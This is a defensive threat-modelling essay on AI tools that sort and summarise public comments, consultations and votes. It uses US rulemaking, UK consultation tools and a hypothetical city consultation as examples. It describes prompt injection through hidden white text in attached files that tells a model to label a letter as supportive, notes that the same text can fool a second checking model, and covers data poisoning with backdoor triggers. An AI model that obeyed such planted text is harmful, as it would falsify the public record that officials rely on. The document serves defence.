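# Threat modelling for AI systems that process public comments, votes and other opinion data

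## Systems that read public input, and the ways they can be attacked

Public bodies, online platforms and researchers collect public opinion through comments on draft regulations, consultations, votes on proposals and surveys. Many now sort, count and summarise this input with AI, particularly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write and classify language. Most of these systems accept input from anyone, including people who want to distort the result.

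A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, by what route, and what the operator does about each route. The systems described here must protect the opinion signal, meaning any input or count that somebody takes as evidence of what people think. A single comment, vote, rating or survey answer is an opinion signal, and so is the total at the top of a web page.

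### Six types of system

Much of the evidence comes from comment analysis in rulemaking. In the United States, a federal agency must normally publish a draft regulation and take comments on it, usually through the website Regulations.gov. Software then groups the duplicates, sorts the rest by topic and summarises them. Consultation summarisers do similar work in Britain, where a department publishes a list of questions and people answer in free text.

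On voting and deliberation platforms, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. On Polis, an open-source platform, each person marks a statement agree, disagree or pass, and the software groups people who vote alike. Some platforms rank statements by bridging, which scores a statement by its support across opposed groups instead of its total support. In some tools, a language model takes everyone's written opinions and drafts a consensus statement that most of the group might accept. Participants rate or criticise the drafts, and the model revises them.

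Survey researchers use models to code open-ended answers, which assistants used to do by hand. AI developers train models on public input, such as the thumbs up or down that users give a chatbot's answers. This training may never produce a published result to check. The opinions become part of the model, where a distortion is harder to notice than a wrong percentage in a report.

### Official use in 2025 and 2026

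The most obvious reason to automate is volume. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published on Regulations.gov's rulemaking dockets (a docket is the public file for one rule). The average was about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, more than five times as many. The rise is due to a few dockets attracting very large, mobilised responses more often than before, not to the number of dockets. The count leaves out agencies that run their own comment systems, such as the Federal Communications Commission, whose net neutrality proposals drew more than 20 million comments.

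In Britain the main tool is Consult, built by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It finds themes in the responses, sorts each response under them and shows officials the results on a dashboard. Its first live use was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page on the tool, reports an F1 score of 0.76 for that consultation and says reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60 percent of responses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tool's theme assignments that reviewers agreed with) and recall (the share of the reviewers' assignments that the tool found). For a later and larger exercise, the Independent Water Commission's call for views, the government reported scores of 0.79 and 0.82 in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’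 money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Two human reviewers agreed with each other less well, at 0.74.

These numbers are respectable for reading comprehension, but they don't measure whether a response came from the person it names. There is also little human reading that might catch a misattributed response. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 water responses in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours on checks. That is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can only have sampled. This is by design. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that officials would stop reviewing every response individually on major consultations, though they would always review the themes and the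 sorting. As of July 2026, departments had to join a waitlist, and the sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), gives 2027 as the date for the full rollout across government.

The Department for Transport has a separate Consultation Analysis Tool, which it has used on its national transport strategy and on driving-test booking rules. A language model proposes themes and people review them. Several models then classify each response, and a theme is assigned only if a majority of them agree. Analysts write the report and pick the quotations. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the evaluation found the tool systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, so their responses are more likely to be misclassified even without an attack. Local government is starting to use similar tools. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation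 analysis* (2026) describes a pilot, backed by the housing ministry, that groups and summarises responses to local development plans.

Use in the United States is more uneven and harder to see from outside. Erickson's *AI and Public Comment* draws on 26 interviews with staff at state agencies in Oregon and Washington and at federal agencies. Some had tried putting comments into a chatbot and asking for themes, while others had comment software with built-in summaries and sentiment detection. He lists possible uses throughout the process, including extracting text from attachments, detecting a commenter's stance, grouping duplicates, summarising, and tidying the prose of replies. One interviewee used AI only to find where a subject came up in the letters, and then read the letters.

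At the federal level, Skerry (2026) writes in *Don't Believe the Hype* that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has explored using AI to sort comments into topics. She also cites a lawsuit in which a student advocacy group says the Department of Education appears to have used AI to review and answer comments. Skerry writes for Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, and the lawsuit's claim is still an allegation. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements in administrative procedure, may provide a fuller picture. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) describes its new project on how agencies process comments, including with AI tools. Recommendations are due to go before ACUS members in December 2027 or June 2028.

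### One pipeline from start to finish

A complete pipeline is easiest to follow in an example from outside government. On May 29, 2026, OMB proposed to overhaul the Uniform Guidance, the framework for more than $1 trillion in federal grants and other assistance. Among other changes, political appointees would review discretionary awards before agencies issued them. *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) analysed all of the roughly 51,000 comments posted between May 29 and July 9.

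The comments came from Regulations.gov, along with the text of attached letters and PDFs. A language model recorded each comment's position on the rule, the concerns it raised and the kind of person or organisation behind it. A second pass checked those labels. Separate steps grouped near-identical submissions into form-letter campaigns and linked each comment to the sections of the rule it cited. The results went into an interactive dashboard.

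About 94 percent of the comments opposed the rule and 6 percent supported it. Roughly two-thirds objected to the politicisation of grant decisions, and more than half feared that the rule would sideline scientific peer review. The grouping step identified 210 campaigns, which accounted for about 8,400 comments, or 16 percent of the total. One in eight opposing comments came from a form letter, while nearly nine in ten supportive comments, about 2,500, were copies of a single letter.

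The result depends heavily on that grouping step. Removing every form letter leaves some 42,000 opposing comments and at most about 400 supportive ones, which raises opposition from 94 percent to 99. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and whoever runs the pipeline chooses between them.

Researchers at the University of North Carolina, working with the news outlet STAT, also put comments from the docket through a language model. According to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026), they found about 95 percent opposed and 1 percent in support. The two teams' figures for opposition agree to within a point, but their figures for support, which are more fragile because the category is small, differ by a factor of six. The gap in support is about the size of the one supportive form letter, which made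 up 5 percent of the comments that Marcum and Haddad processed. That may be coincidence, since the teams may not have used the same comments.

Marcum and Haddad also call the opposition overwhelmingly grassroots, but the evidence for this is weaker. Organisations such as the American Physical Society had mobilised their members through platforms that helped people write their comments. A letter written with such help can have unique wording, so the grouping step may treat it as independent. None of the steps Marcum and Haddad describe tests whether a named commenter exists. The article's title also overstates what a docket can show, because commenters select themselves and a finding about 94 percent of commenters can't be extended to the public.

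The July analysis also covered only a little under a third of the comments eventually posted to the docket, which totalled 164,654 (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). Meanwhile, the press was quoting 500,000. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (Haddad and Marcum, 2026) showed that this figure came from a counter any submitter could inflate.

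### What US law asks agencies to weigh

Even if the 94 percent figure is accurate, the law gives it no fixed weight. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind notice and comment, entitles the public to submit "data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider the relevant matter in them and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts also require it to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. This duty is the same whether the agency receives one such comment or ten thousand copies of it. Marcum and Paine point out that the Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments.

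The rule makes sense because comments are meant to help an agency avoid errors and decide on better information. A referendum would need a defined electorate and one vote per person, and a docket has neither. Agency practice seems consistent with the rule. The political scientist Steven Balla and his co-authors reviewed 1,000 mass comment campaigns at the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *GSA Moving to Deal with Mass and Fake Comments* (2020), the agency responded to the vast majority of the campaigns but put few of the changes they wanted into its final rules.

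An attacker who wants a headline will target the totals, which still matter to reporters and elected officials. Individual comments are a more useful target for anyone trying to hide an objection or leave a rule open to challenge in court, because an agency that overlooks a significant argument is legally vulnerable however accurate its percentages are. A summariser that reports only the most frequent themes can create the same legal risk without an attack.

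### Four classes of attack

*Fabricated or coordinated submissions* are the most familiar kind of attack. A fabricated submission has no consenting person behind it, whether the name on it is stolen or invented. In a 2023 British consultation on tobacco and vaping, officials threw out 90,835 of 118,756 responses as fraudulent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants to gain more weight than one person should have. Coordination among real people becomes a problem when the organisers hide it, as in astroturfing, where organised activity is made to look like spontaneous public support or opposition.

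*Manipulated votes* are votes or ratings cast to move a score, either from fake accounts or from real ones whose owners have worked out how the platform computes its rankings. Comments on a docket aren't votes, but they start to function as votes once someone publishes the percentage opposed.

*Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction instead of as data. It is possible because language models receive the operator's directions and the commenter's letter as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them. For example, a commenter could attach a PDF containing an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any model processing the file to record the letter as supportive. A person reading the page would see nothing odd. A single file may be enough, so the attacker doesn't need a crowd.

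*Data poisoning* means altering the data a model learns from or retrieves so that its later outputs change. An agency might train a sorting model on its old dockets, including some in which an interested party had planted comments years earlier. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary testing will probably miss it.

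An attack often does its damage some way from where it enters the system. In a pipeline like the one for the grants rule, the four classes fall as follows.

| Attack | Where it enters | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or coordinated submissions | The comment form and its attachments | Grouping, and every percentage computed afterwards |
| Manipulated votes | The voting or rating screen, on platforms that have one | Scoring and ranking of statements |
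| Prompt injection | The text of a comment or an attached file | Labelling, the second-pass check, any written summary |
| Data poisoning | Training data, archives and staff corrections, often before the consultation opens | Every later run of the model |

The second-pass check is good at catching honest labelling mistakes, but it may not stop an attack. If the checking model reads the same file as the first model, a planted instruction reaches both.

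### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

Volume alone is a poor sign of attack. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) distinguishes three types of comment that officials and journalists tend to confuse. Mass comments are those that members of the public submit in large volumes, including organised batches of identical letters. Computer-generated comments get their substance from software rather than a human. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them. A docket can contain all three types, and a comment can belong to more than one.

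Mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments cause different problems. Mass comments are an administrative problem, and ACUS says it does not regard wide participation, including mass campaigns, as problematic. It suggests that agencies welcome one submission with many signatures in place of many copies. Computer-generated comments may mislead an agency, and they raise a legal question because the statute invites comments from "interested persons". False attribution harms the people whose names it uses, can deceive the agency about who knows what, and may be a crime.

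A mass comment campaign, in which a group organises many similar submissions from real, consenting people, is therefore not an attack, but a falsely attributed submission is one, whatever its text. The computer-generated category is the most outdated, because ACUS defined it in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. Read literally, it now covers a resident who asks a chatbot to put her complaint into good English and sends it under her own name. A submission is fabricated when there is no real person behind it, whether or not software wrote the words. An anonymous submission is not necessarily fabricated, since many agencies accept comments without a name.

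Loosely defined terms can cause errors when someone builds a filter on them. *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) uses "opinion spamming" both for campaign comments that state support or opposition without adding substance and for mass commenting that obscures its source or intentions. A detector built on the first meaning would flag thousands of citizens who signed a letter they agreed with. These would be false positives, meaning genuine submissions flagged as fabricated or coordinated.

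A comment submitted under a stolen name may still point to a real error in a draft rule, and ACUS does not tell agencies to ignore it. If an agency relies on a comment that it knows is falsely attributed, it should put an anonymised version in the docket and note the false attribution when it publishes the final rule.

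## Drawing the system and stating what must hold

The first task in a threat model is to draw every part of the system that data passes through and note who controls each part. *ThreatGPT* (Zisad, 2025), an article on software that drafts threat models for public safety systems, lists, before attackers, threats and remedies, the assets to protect and the entry points through which people reach the system. Assets and entry points come first because nobody can assess a threat to a part that is missing from the drawing.

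### A city asks about a charge on cars

The worked examples from here on use one hypothetical consultation. A city proposes a charge on cars entering its centre and asks the public for views. It gets 10,000 genuine responses, 4,000 in favour of the charge and 6,000 against. Each response has free text, an optional file and votes on a list of statements, such as "Bus fares should come down before the charge starts". People give a name and an email address, and the city doesn't check either.

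A language model from an outside supplier labels each response as for or against, assigns it themes and writes a summary of the whole set. A public dashboard shows the totals. Officials give the summary and the totals to the councillors, who vote on the charge. The city archives the responses and, a year later, uses them to train a chatbot that answers residents' questions.

Here the correct figure is 40 percent in favour, so we can calculate the error in any other figure the dashboard shows. We couldn't measure an attack's effect this exactly in a real consultation, because nobody would know the true split.

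### Listing the parts

Threat modellers usually draw a data-flow diagram, with boxes for people and organisations outside the system, circles for software that processes data, parallel lines for places that store it, and arrows for its movement. Including every element matters more than the choice of symbols. The right-hand column below lists items that a first draft could easily miss.

| Kind of part | In the city's consultation | Easy to forget |
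|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Free text, files, votes, names, email addresses | Hidden text inside files; any number that a respondent types into the form |
| Stores | The database of responses and files | The archive; spreadsheets of staff corrections |
| Models | The model that labels and summarises | Its prompt; the software that turns a PDF into plain text; the chatbot |
| Outputs | The summary and the dashboard totals | Data files for the public to download; the chatbot's answers |
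| Decisions | The councillors' vote | What reporters write; which objections the city answers; legal advice |

The prompt, the city's written instructions to the model, belongs on the drawing because its wording can change the result. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) tested prompts on disputed questions about transport and public space, where a model had to recommend a left-leaning option, a right-leaning option or a compromise. The model chose the compromise 24 percent of the time with one author's prompt, and 48 to 52 percent with prompts from a shared collection that drew on community groups in Montréal. Mushkani deliberately made the single-author prompt opinionated and used only one model, and recommending an option is a different task from summarising letters, so the result is weak evidence of how far an ordinary official's prompt would skew a summary. It is still a good reason to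 record who wrote the city's prompt, who may edit it and which version ran.

The list of decisions should also include those other than the vote. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* reports that lawyers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) check comments for signs that the commenter may sue, and review the agency's replies before publication. A summary that leaves out a legal objection could mislead them. Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB official quoted by Rutgers Bloustein School, said that no administration lets comment totals affect its final decisions on a regulation. The totals may well matter more to city councillors, because they have to win elections and face a yes-or-no vote.

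### Marking the trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from people the operator does not control into a part of the system that relies on it. To find the boundaries, the analyst works out, for each arrow, who could have chosen the data at its start and what the part at its end relies on without checking. A double bar marks each boundary in this sketch of the city's system.

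```
residents            ||  form -> database
database             ||  model and prompt -> labels and summary
votes and labels     ||  dashboard -> councillors, press
database -> archive  ||  chatbot training -> chatbot -> residents
outside supplier     ||  model
```

The comment form is the obvious entry point. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a commenter on Regulations.gov can attach files of up to 10 megabytes, chooses to file as an individual, an organisation or anonymously, and must pass a reCAPTCHA test meant to stop automated programs. The test does not verify the commenter's identity.

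The boundary between the database and the model is easier to miss. The city owns the database, but strangers wrote the letters in it, so the letters are still untrusted. The model receives them together with the city's prompt, which makes prompt injection possible. As one safeguard, Mushkani recommends hard boundaries between a model's tools and untrusted content. The drawing should also show how much the model reads at once. If the model labels responses one at a time, a manipulative letter may spoil only its own label, but if it summarises 500 letters together, that letter may also affect how it treats the other 499.

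Labels need the same suspicion because the respondent's text helps to produce them, even though a database entry of "in favour" looks like the city's own data. The archive creates a similar problem a year later, when the people training the chatbot may not realise that anyone with a web browser could add to what looks like a tidy municipal dataset.

### Five properties to protect

With the drawing done, the city writes down what must stay true of the system even when somebody attacks it.

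1. Identity: each submission comes from the person named on it.
2. Single counting: no one counts more than once.
3. Faithfulness: the labels and the summary match what people wrote.
4. Traceability: a checker can follow every output back to its inputs.
5. Openness: people who want to respond still can.

Identity and single counting can fail separately. A thousand letters under stolen names breach identity. A resident who sends three letters under her own name breaches only single counting, if the city counts all three. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that users of federal comment websites could draw wrong conclusions about who sent a comment and how many people commented. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *How We Handle Your Comments* explains that the agency does not verify the details that submitters give. An anonymous comment can't breach identity because it names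 nobody, but it gives staff little information for detecting duplicates.

The city must also decide whether to count submissions or people. A petition with 800 signatures could count as one submission or as 800 people. Either choice is defensible as long as the dashboard shows which one the city made.

Percentages are a poor test of faithfulness. A model could label all 10,000 responses correctly and still omit from its summary the one letter pointing out that the charge zone includes the only dialysis clinic. For traceability, the city needs to be able to rebuild the dashboard from its records, which should include 4,000 "in favour" labels, each linked to a response and to the versions of the prompt and model that produced the label. Respondents also need a way to trace their own responses. OSHA explains that commenters on Regulations.gov receive a tracking number only if they tick a box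 asking for one.

Openness often conflicts with identity and single counting. If the city demanded a passport from every respondent, it would stop most fabrication, but it would also lose residents who have no passport or who fear their employer will find out what they wrote. A dispute of this kind arose in August 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, disabled a tool called the POST API. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) explains that the tool let outside groups collect comments on their own websites and submit them. People could still comment directly. Skerry, in *No Comment*, argues that the closure gives corporations and their lobbyists an advantage. Her organisation used the tool, so it has both an interest in the matter and first-hand knowledge of what the tool did. The city should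 record the loss of a route for honest respondents as damage, just as it records fraud. Otherwise its threat model will miss attackers who succeed by flooding the form until officials close it early.

### Applying the main methods

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist with six categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). An analyst checks each part of the drawing against all six. For the city, spoofing covers stolen names, and repudiation covers a summary that nobody can link to a prompt. Elevation of privilege describes an instruction hidden in a file well, because a respondent who is only entitled to give an opinion gains the power to direct the model.

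STRIDE's information disclosure category covers a privacy risk that the five properties leave out. People put medical and family details in letters about car charges, and a chatbot trained on the archive might repeat them, so the city should treat privacy as a further duty. STRIDE is weaker at identifying attacks that rely on many responses. An analyst who examines 3,000 fabricated responses one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, because the harm appears only when the city adds them up.

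An attack tree, a method popularised by the security writer Bruce Schneier in 1999, starts from the attacker's goal. The top of the city's tree would be "the dashboard shows a majority in favour". The branches below it are alternative routes to that goal, such as adding fabricated responses, changing the labels on genuine ones or altering the total directly. Some routes need several things at once. Fabrication, for example, might need a list of names, varied text and a way past the form's limits.

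An analyst who assigns a cost to each task can use the tree to calculate the cost of the whole attack. The costs are added together when the attacker needs every task, but only the cheapest route counts when any one will do. If the names cost $300, the text $50 and getting past the form $150, fabrication costs $500. But if the attacker can alter the total for nothing, the goal costs nothing, and tripling the price of names would not protect the city. The main weakness of attack trees is that they contain only the goals and routes that somebody thought of.

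Three further methods deal specifically with attacks on AI. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants at that stage) and technique (how the attacker gets it). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports monthly releases, at least 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project, and a filter for telling emerging threats from mature ones. Because ATLAS changes quickly, a threat model that cites it should give the date of the version. The project that added the 45 or more techniques and sub-techniques also wrote practice scenarios for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, which the city could adapt for its own chatbot.

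ATLAS fits a consultation imperfectly because most of it concerns intruders. In its data file, MITRE describes initial access as gaining a first foothold in the system, but anyone can get that foothold by filling in the city's form. The entry closest to a flood of false responses is *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, which covers junk that makes analysts waste time correcting wrong inferences. The bigger danger in a consultation is that nobody corrects those inferences and the junk is counted as opinion.

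The entries on data have similar gaps. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers altering part of a dataset to make it less useful or less trusted, and *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers posting altered data where a victim may pick it up. Someone attacking the city's chatbot needn't publish a dataset, because the form sends text straight to the archive. An opponent of the consultation might want to submit bad inputs until staff lose confidence in the model and go back to doing the work by hand, which is closer to MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*.

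*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more useful as a vocabulary than as a checklist. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage matters for the city because a single letter can affect the labelling model in the week it arrives and the chatbot a year later. According to a presentation by Vassilev, additions in the 2025 edition include an index to individual attacks and mitigations, and material on agents, supply chains, and direct and indirect prompt injection. An attacker can inject instructions directly by typing them to the model, or indirectly by putting them in material that someone else's model will read, such as a file attached to a consultation response.

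The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, keeps a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition, which also covers poisoned data, leaks of sensitive information and improper output handling, where software relies on a model's output without checking it. This last risk arises at the boundary between the city's labels and its dashboard. The list is short enough for officials to go through with a supplier in one meeting, but it has no entry for fake members of the public.

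DISARM, an open catalogue of techniques in influence operations, fills that gap. It covers operations from planning to the attacker's own assessment of the results, and its techniques include creating fake accounts, manipulating online polls and flooding a channel with content. It has little on what happens inside a model. Honest campaigners also use some of the techniques it lists, such as preparing messages and recruiting people to repeat them. *Public Pressure*, which matches millions of US comments from 2005 to 2020 to the groups behind them, finds that 100 organisations mobilised over 80 percent of public comments and that astroturf campaigns were rare. Chatbots have made astroturfing cheaper since then, so it may no longer be as rare. Even so, an analyst who treated every match with DISARM as a sign of attack would probably flag far more real campaigns than false ones.

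The table applies all six methods to three threats against the city. The 3,000 fabricated responses are all in favour and would raise apparent support from 40 percent to 54 percent (7,000 of 13,000).

| Method | 3,000 fabricated responses | An instruction hidden in an attached file | False claims planted for the chatbot to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Partly: stolen names are spoofing, but each response looks valid alone | Yes, as elevation of privilege | Yes, as tampering, if the archive is on the drawing |
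| Attack tree | Yes, as a route to a false majority | Yes, as another route to it | Only if someone draws a second tree for the chatbot |
| MITRE ATLAS | Partly, as chaff that wastes staff time | Yes, as prompt injection | Yes, as poisoned training data |
| NIST taxonomy | Poorly: it classifies attacks on models, and the model may label every response correctly | Yes, as indirect prompt injection | Yes, as poisoning at the training stage |
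| OWASP list | No | Yes, as its first entry | Yes, as data and model poisoning |
| DISARM | Yes, as fake accounts and flooding | No | Partly: it covers planting content, but not training on it |

The AI catalogues are weakest on fabricated responses, which need no knowledge of AI to produce. A small team would do better to start with STRIDE and one attack tree, because both work from the city's own drawing, and then use the OWASP list and DISARM to look for threats it has missed. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy are more useful later, when the team needs precise names for attacks and examples to test against.

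### The Regulations.gov counter

The press took its figure of 500,000 comments from a Regulations.gov counter with a fault that a drawing of this kind would have exposed. A commenter who attached a file could tick a box to indicate that it held comments from more than one person or organisation, then type in how many. The site accepted any number from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the docket's public total.

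Haddad and Marcum tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket about land with wilderness characteristics. On the morning of July 16, 2026, the docket had received 310 comments. They submitted one comment with an attachment and claimed that it represented 999,999 entities. The next day the site showed more than a million comments received and 301 posted.

Chemnick (2026), in *Trump grant rule sparks fears of politicized federal funding*, reported that the grants rule had received nearly half a million comments. McKenzie (2026), reporting for the American Institute of Physics, gave a total of 496,769, of which just over 50,000 were public. Marcum and Haddad initially wrote, in their July 13 analysis, that over 200,000 more comments were waiting for publication. Days later they argued that most of the backlog did not exist and that the true count was probably closer to the number already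 posted. The docket ended with 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted. Marcum and Haddad were right to distrust the half-million figure, though more than 100,000 further comments did appear.

Asking who chose the data at the start of the arrow, the question used to find trust boundaries, would have exposed the fault. Whoever filled in the form chose the counter's number, and nothing checked it before it reached the public page. Single counting fails because one person can count as 999,999. Trying to rebuild the total from the submissions would also have exposed the fault. ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP list would have been little help because the process contains no model. If the city's form had the same field, one favourable petition claiming 2,001 signatures would turn 40 percent support into a bare majority, 6,001 of 12,001.

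GSA removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026. Marcum and Haddad established the date from archived copies of the site's code, which still had the question at 12:15 that afternoon but not at 3:14. On September 10, GSA relabelled the total to make clear that it includes unpublished submissions, but did not correct the old totals.

An agency can receive more comments than it posts without any cheating. Staff may still be reviewing some comments or may have withheld them. The Fish and Wildlife Service explains that the total counts each signatory to a petition or form letter separately, and that the discrepancy "is not an error". Steven Balla told Federal News Network that an agency may record a mass campaign's sponsor and size and post one example of the letter. BLM has had a similar policy since March 2020, according to GAO. The test docket now shows 1,037,743 comments received.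 Without the 999,999 from the test, 37,744 remain, more than eight times the 4,477 posted. Either a form-letter campaign or somebody else's inflated entry could explain that difference.

To find out whether anyone else had used the field, Marcum and Haddad randomly sampled 300 proposed rules whose comment periods closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. The two counts were close for most of these rules. The table lists some of the largest gaps they report, with the best available explanation for each.

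| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLM wilderness lands (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | 999,999 came from the test; the rest is unclear |
| Federal aviation order on one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably inflated, though Marcum and Haddad can't prove it |
| OMB grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Petition signatures, inflated entries or both |
| EPA rule on the Waters of the United States | 121,798 | 2,095 | Largely form letters, for which EPA posted 47 campaign records |
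| Copyright Office rule on royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Probably inflated, again without proof |

Marcum and Haddad treat the posted figure as the true count for the grants rule, but that figure is too low if a petition with 20,000 real signatures appears as one posted comment, and too high if some of the posted names are false. Marcum and Paine count only published comments in their history of the site. This keeps errors from the faulty field out of their figures but understates campaigns wherever an agency posts one letter on behalf of thousands.

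Removing the field may also have been the wrong remedy. A reader who commented on Haddad and Marcum's article describes auditing every attachment from 2005 to 2020 submitted as representing more than 99 comments. According to this reader, none of the inflated numbers came from legitimate organisations, which don't want to be caught lying by the agencies they are trying to persuade. Groups that still want a high count will now tell their supporters to comment one by one. That makes taking part harder and gives officials more comments to handle, so more get lost. The reader would allow bulk uploads only from official organisations that identify themselves, for instance with a tax number.

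This seems workable. If about 100 organisations mobilise most mass comments, as *Public Pressure* found, a fairly short register would cover most of the volume. The evidence that such organisations are honest is weaker, because it comes from a brief online reply about a period that ended in 2020. A tax number also shows only who made a claim, so the signatories could still be fictional. Petitions to the Fish and Wildlife Service often include the signatories' details, so an agency could require the list and compare it with the claimed number. The city could accept petitions from named organisations and keep their signatures out of its main total. Its dashboard might show 10,000 responses and, on a separate line, a petition for which a residents' association claims 800 signatures. Any councillor who doubted the 800 could ask the association for the names.

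## Describing attackers and what an attack costs them

The city needs to describe its likely attackers before it can choose controls. For example, a register of named organisations would deter a group that has to deal with the same officials again next year, but it would do little to deter a prankster, who has no reputation to lose.

Labels such as "hacktivist" or "nation state" describe attackers poorly. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), a report from the US Sandia National Laboratories, argues that these labels reinforce assumptions about motives and resources and obscure what an attacker can do. It instead rates attackers on separate attributes of commitment (intensity, stealth and available time) and resources (technical staff, knowledge and access).

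The most useful attributes for describing someone attacking a consultation are goal, access, knowledge, budget and tolerance for getting caught. Budget is included because Sandia's knowledge attribute excludes skills bought from outside, and the attacker can buy most of what the attack requires.

### Goals, access and knowledge

An attacker may want to change the measured opinion, hide an argument, overwhelm the staff or discredit the process. Someone who wants the dashboard to show a majority needs the false responses to go unnoticed, but an attacker trying to discredit the consultation may prefer the city to find them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that some attackers may welcome exposure, because news of manipulation can cause as much confusion as a successful deception. For example, an opponent of the car charge could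 send 500 clumsy copies of a letter supporting it, then tip off a reporter so that the real supporters get the blame.

NIST (2025) classifies attackers' goals as attacks on availability, integrity or privacy. Overwhelming the staff is an attack on availability, and changing a total or hiding an argument is an attack on integrity. Discrediting the process fits none of the three well, because it can succeed while every part of the system works correctly.

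Anyone who fills in the city's form gets user-level access. The city can limit this access but can't withdraw it without ending the consultation. The city or its supplier grants access to the prompt, the training data or the servers to particular people, and can revoke it. However, this year's archived responses become next year's training data, so people with only user-level access can still add to that data.

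NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing, and grey-box when the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. Most respondents start with almost no knowledge of the model. But if the city's supplier sells the same model to anyone, an attacker can test letters on it before submitting them. Publishing the city's prompt would be good for accountability, but it would also make those tests more accurate.

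The profiles below are starting assumptions for the city, which it should revise as evidence comes in.

| Attacker | Usual goal | Access | Knowledge | Budget | If caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid campaign firm | Change the total for a client | The form | Forms and filters, from earlier jobs | The client's fee | Loses clients, may face prosecution |
| Interest group | Change the total or promote an argument | The form, contacts with officials | Strong on procedure | Varies widely | Loses credibility with officials |
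| Foreign state | Discredit the process or move the result | The form, possibly a supplier or employee | Potentially deep | Large | Denies it |
| Lone prankster | Embarrass the city | The form | Whatever is public | Almost nothing | May boast about it |
| Ordinary participant | Get one point into the summary | The form | Guesswork | Nothing | Is embarrassed |
| Insider | Get a result that suits a policy or employer | Prompt, model, categories | Nearly complete | None needed | May call it professional judgment |

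In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart rate adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, and note that many are at different levels on different attributes. Averaging the ratings would understate the threat from an insider, who may have little technical skill but can change everything that matters.

States are the hardest attackers to observe. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) describes state operations against AI data as patient, deniable and often run partly through outsourced proxies. A state is unlikely to target a consultation on a city's car charge, but a national consultation on energy or defence might be more tempting.

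Ordinary participants are the hardest to classify. A resident who writes "please record this as strong opposition" is telling officials what she thinks. If she hides the same sentence in white text so that only the model will read it, officials should treat that as an attack. They should still count her opposition, because she is a real person and the opinion is hers.

### The arithmetic of influence

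Suppose there are N genuine responses, a share p of them in favour, and an attacker adds m fabricated responses, all in favour. The measured share is:

```
(pN + m) / (N + m)
```

In the city's consultation, N is 10,000 and p is 0.4. Adding 2,000 fabricated responses gives 6,000 in favour out of 12,000, so 40 percent becomes 50. To find the number needed for any target share t, set the formula equal to t and solve for m:

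```
m = N(t - p) / (1 - t)
```

Reaching 60 percent support takes 5,000 fabricated responses, and reaching 75 percent takes 14,000. If true support were already 49 percent, 200 would be enough to reach 50 percent, so close consultations take the fewest fabricated responses to swing. If a filter removes nine in ten fabricated responses, the attacker has to send 20,000 to get 2,000 through.

Losing genuine responses can have the same effect. If 2,000 opponents give up on the form, or a badly designed filter deletes their responses, the dashboard shows 4,000 in favour out of 8,000, which is also 50 percent.

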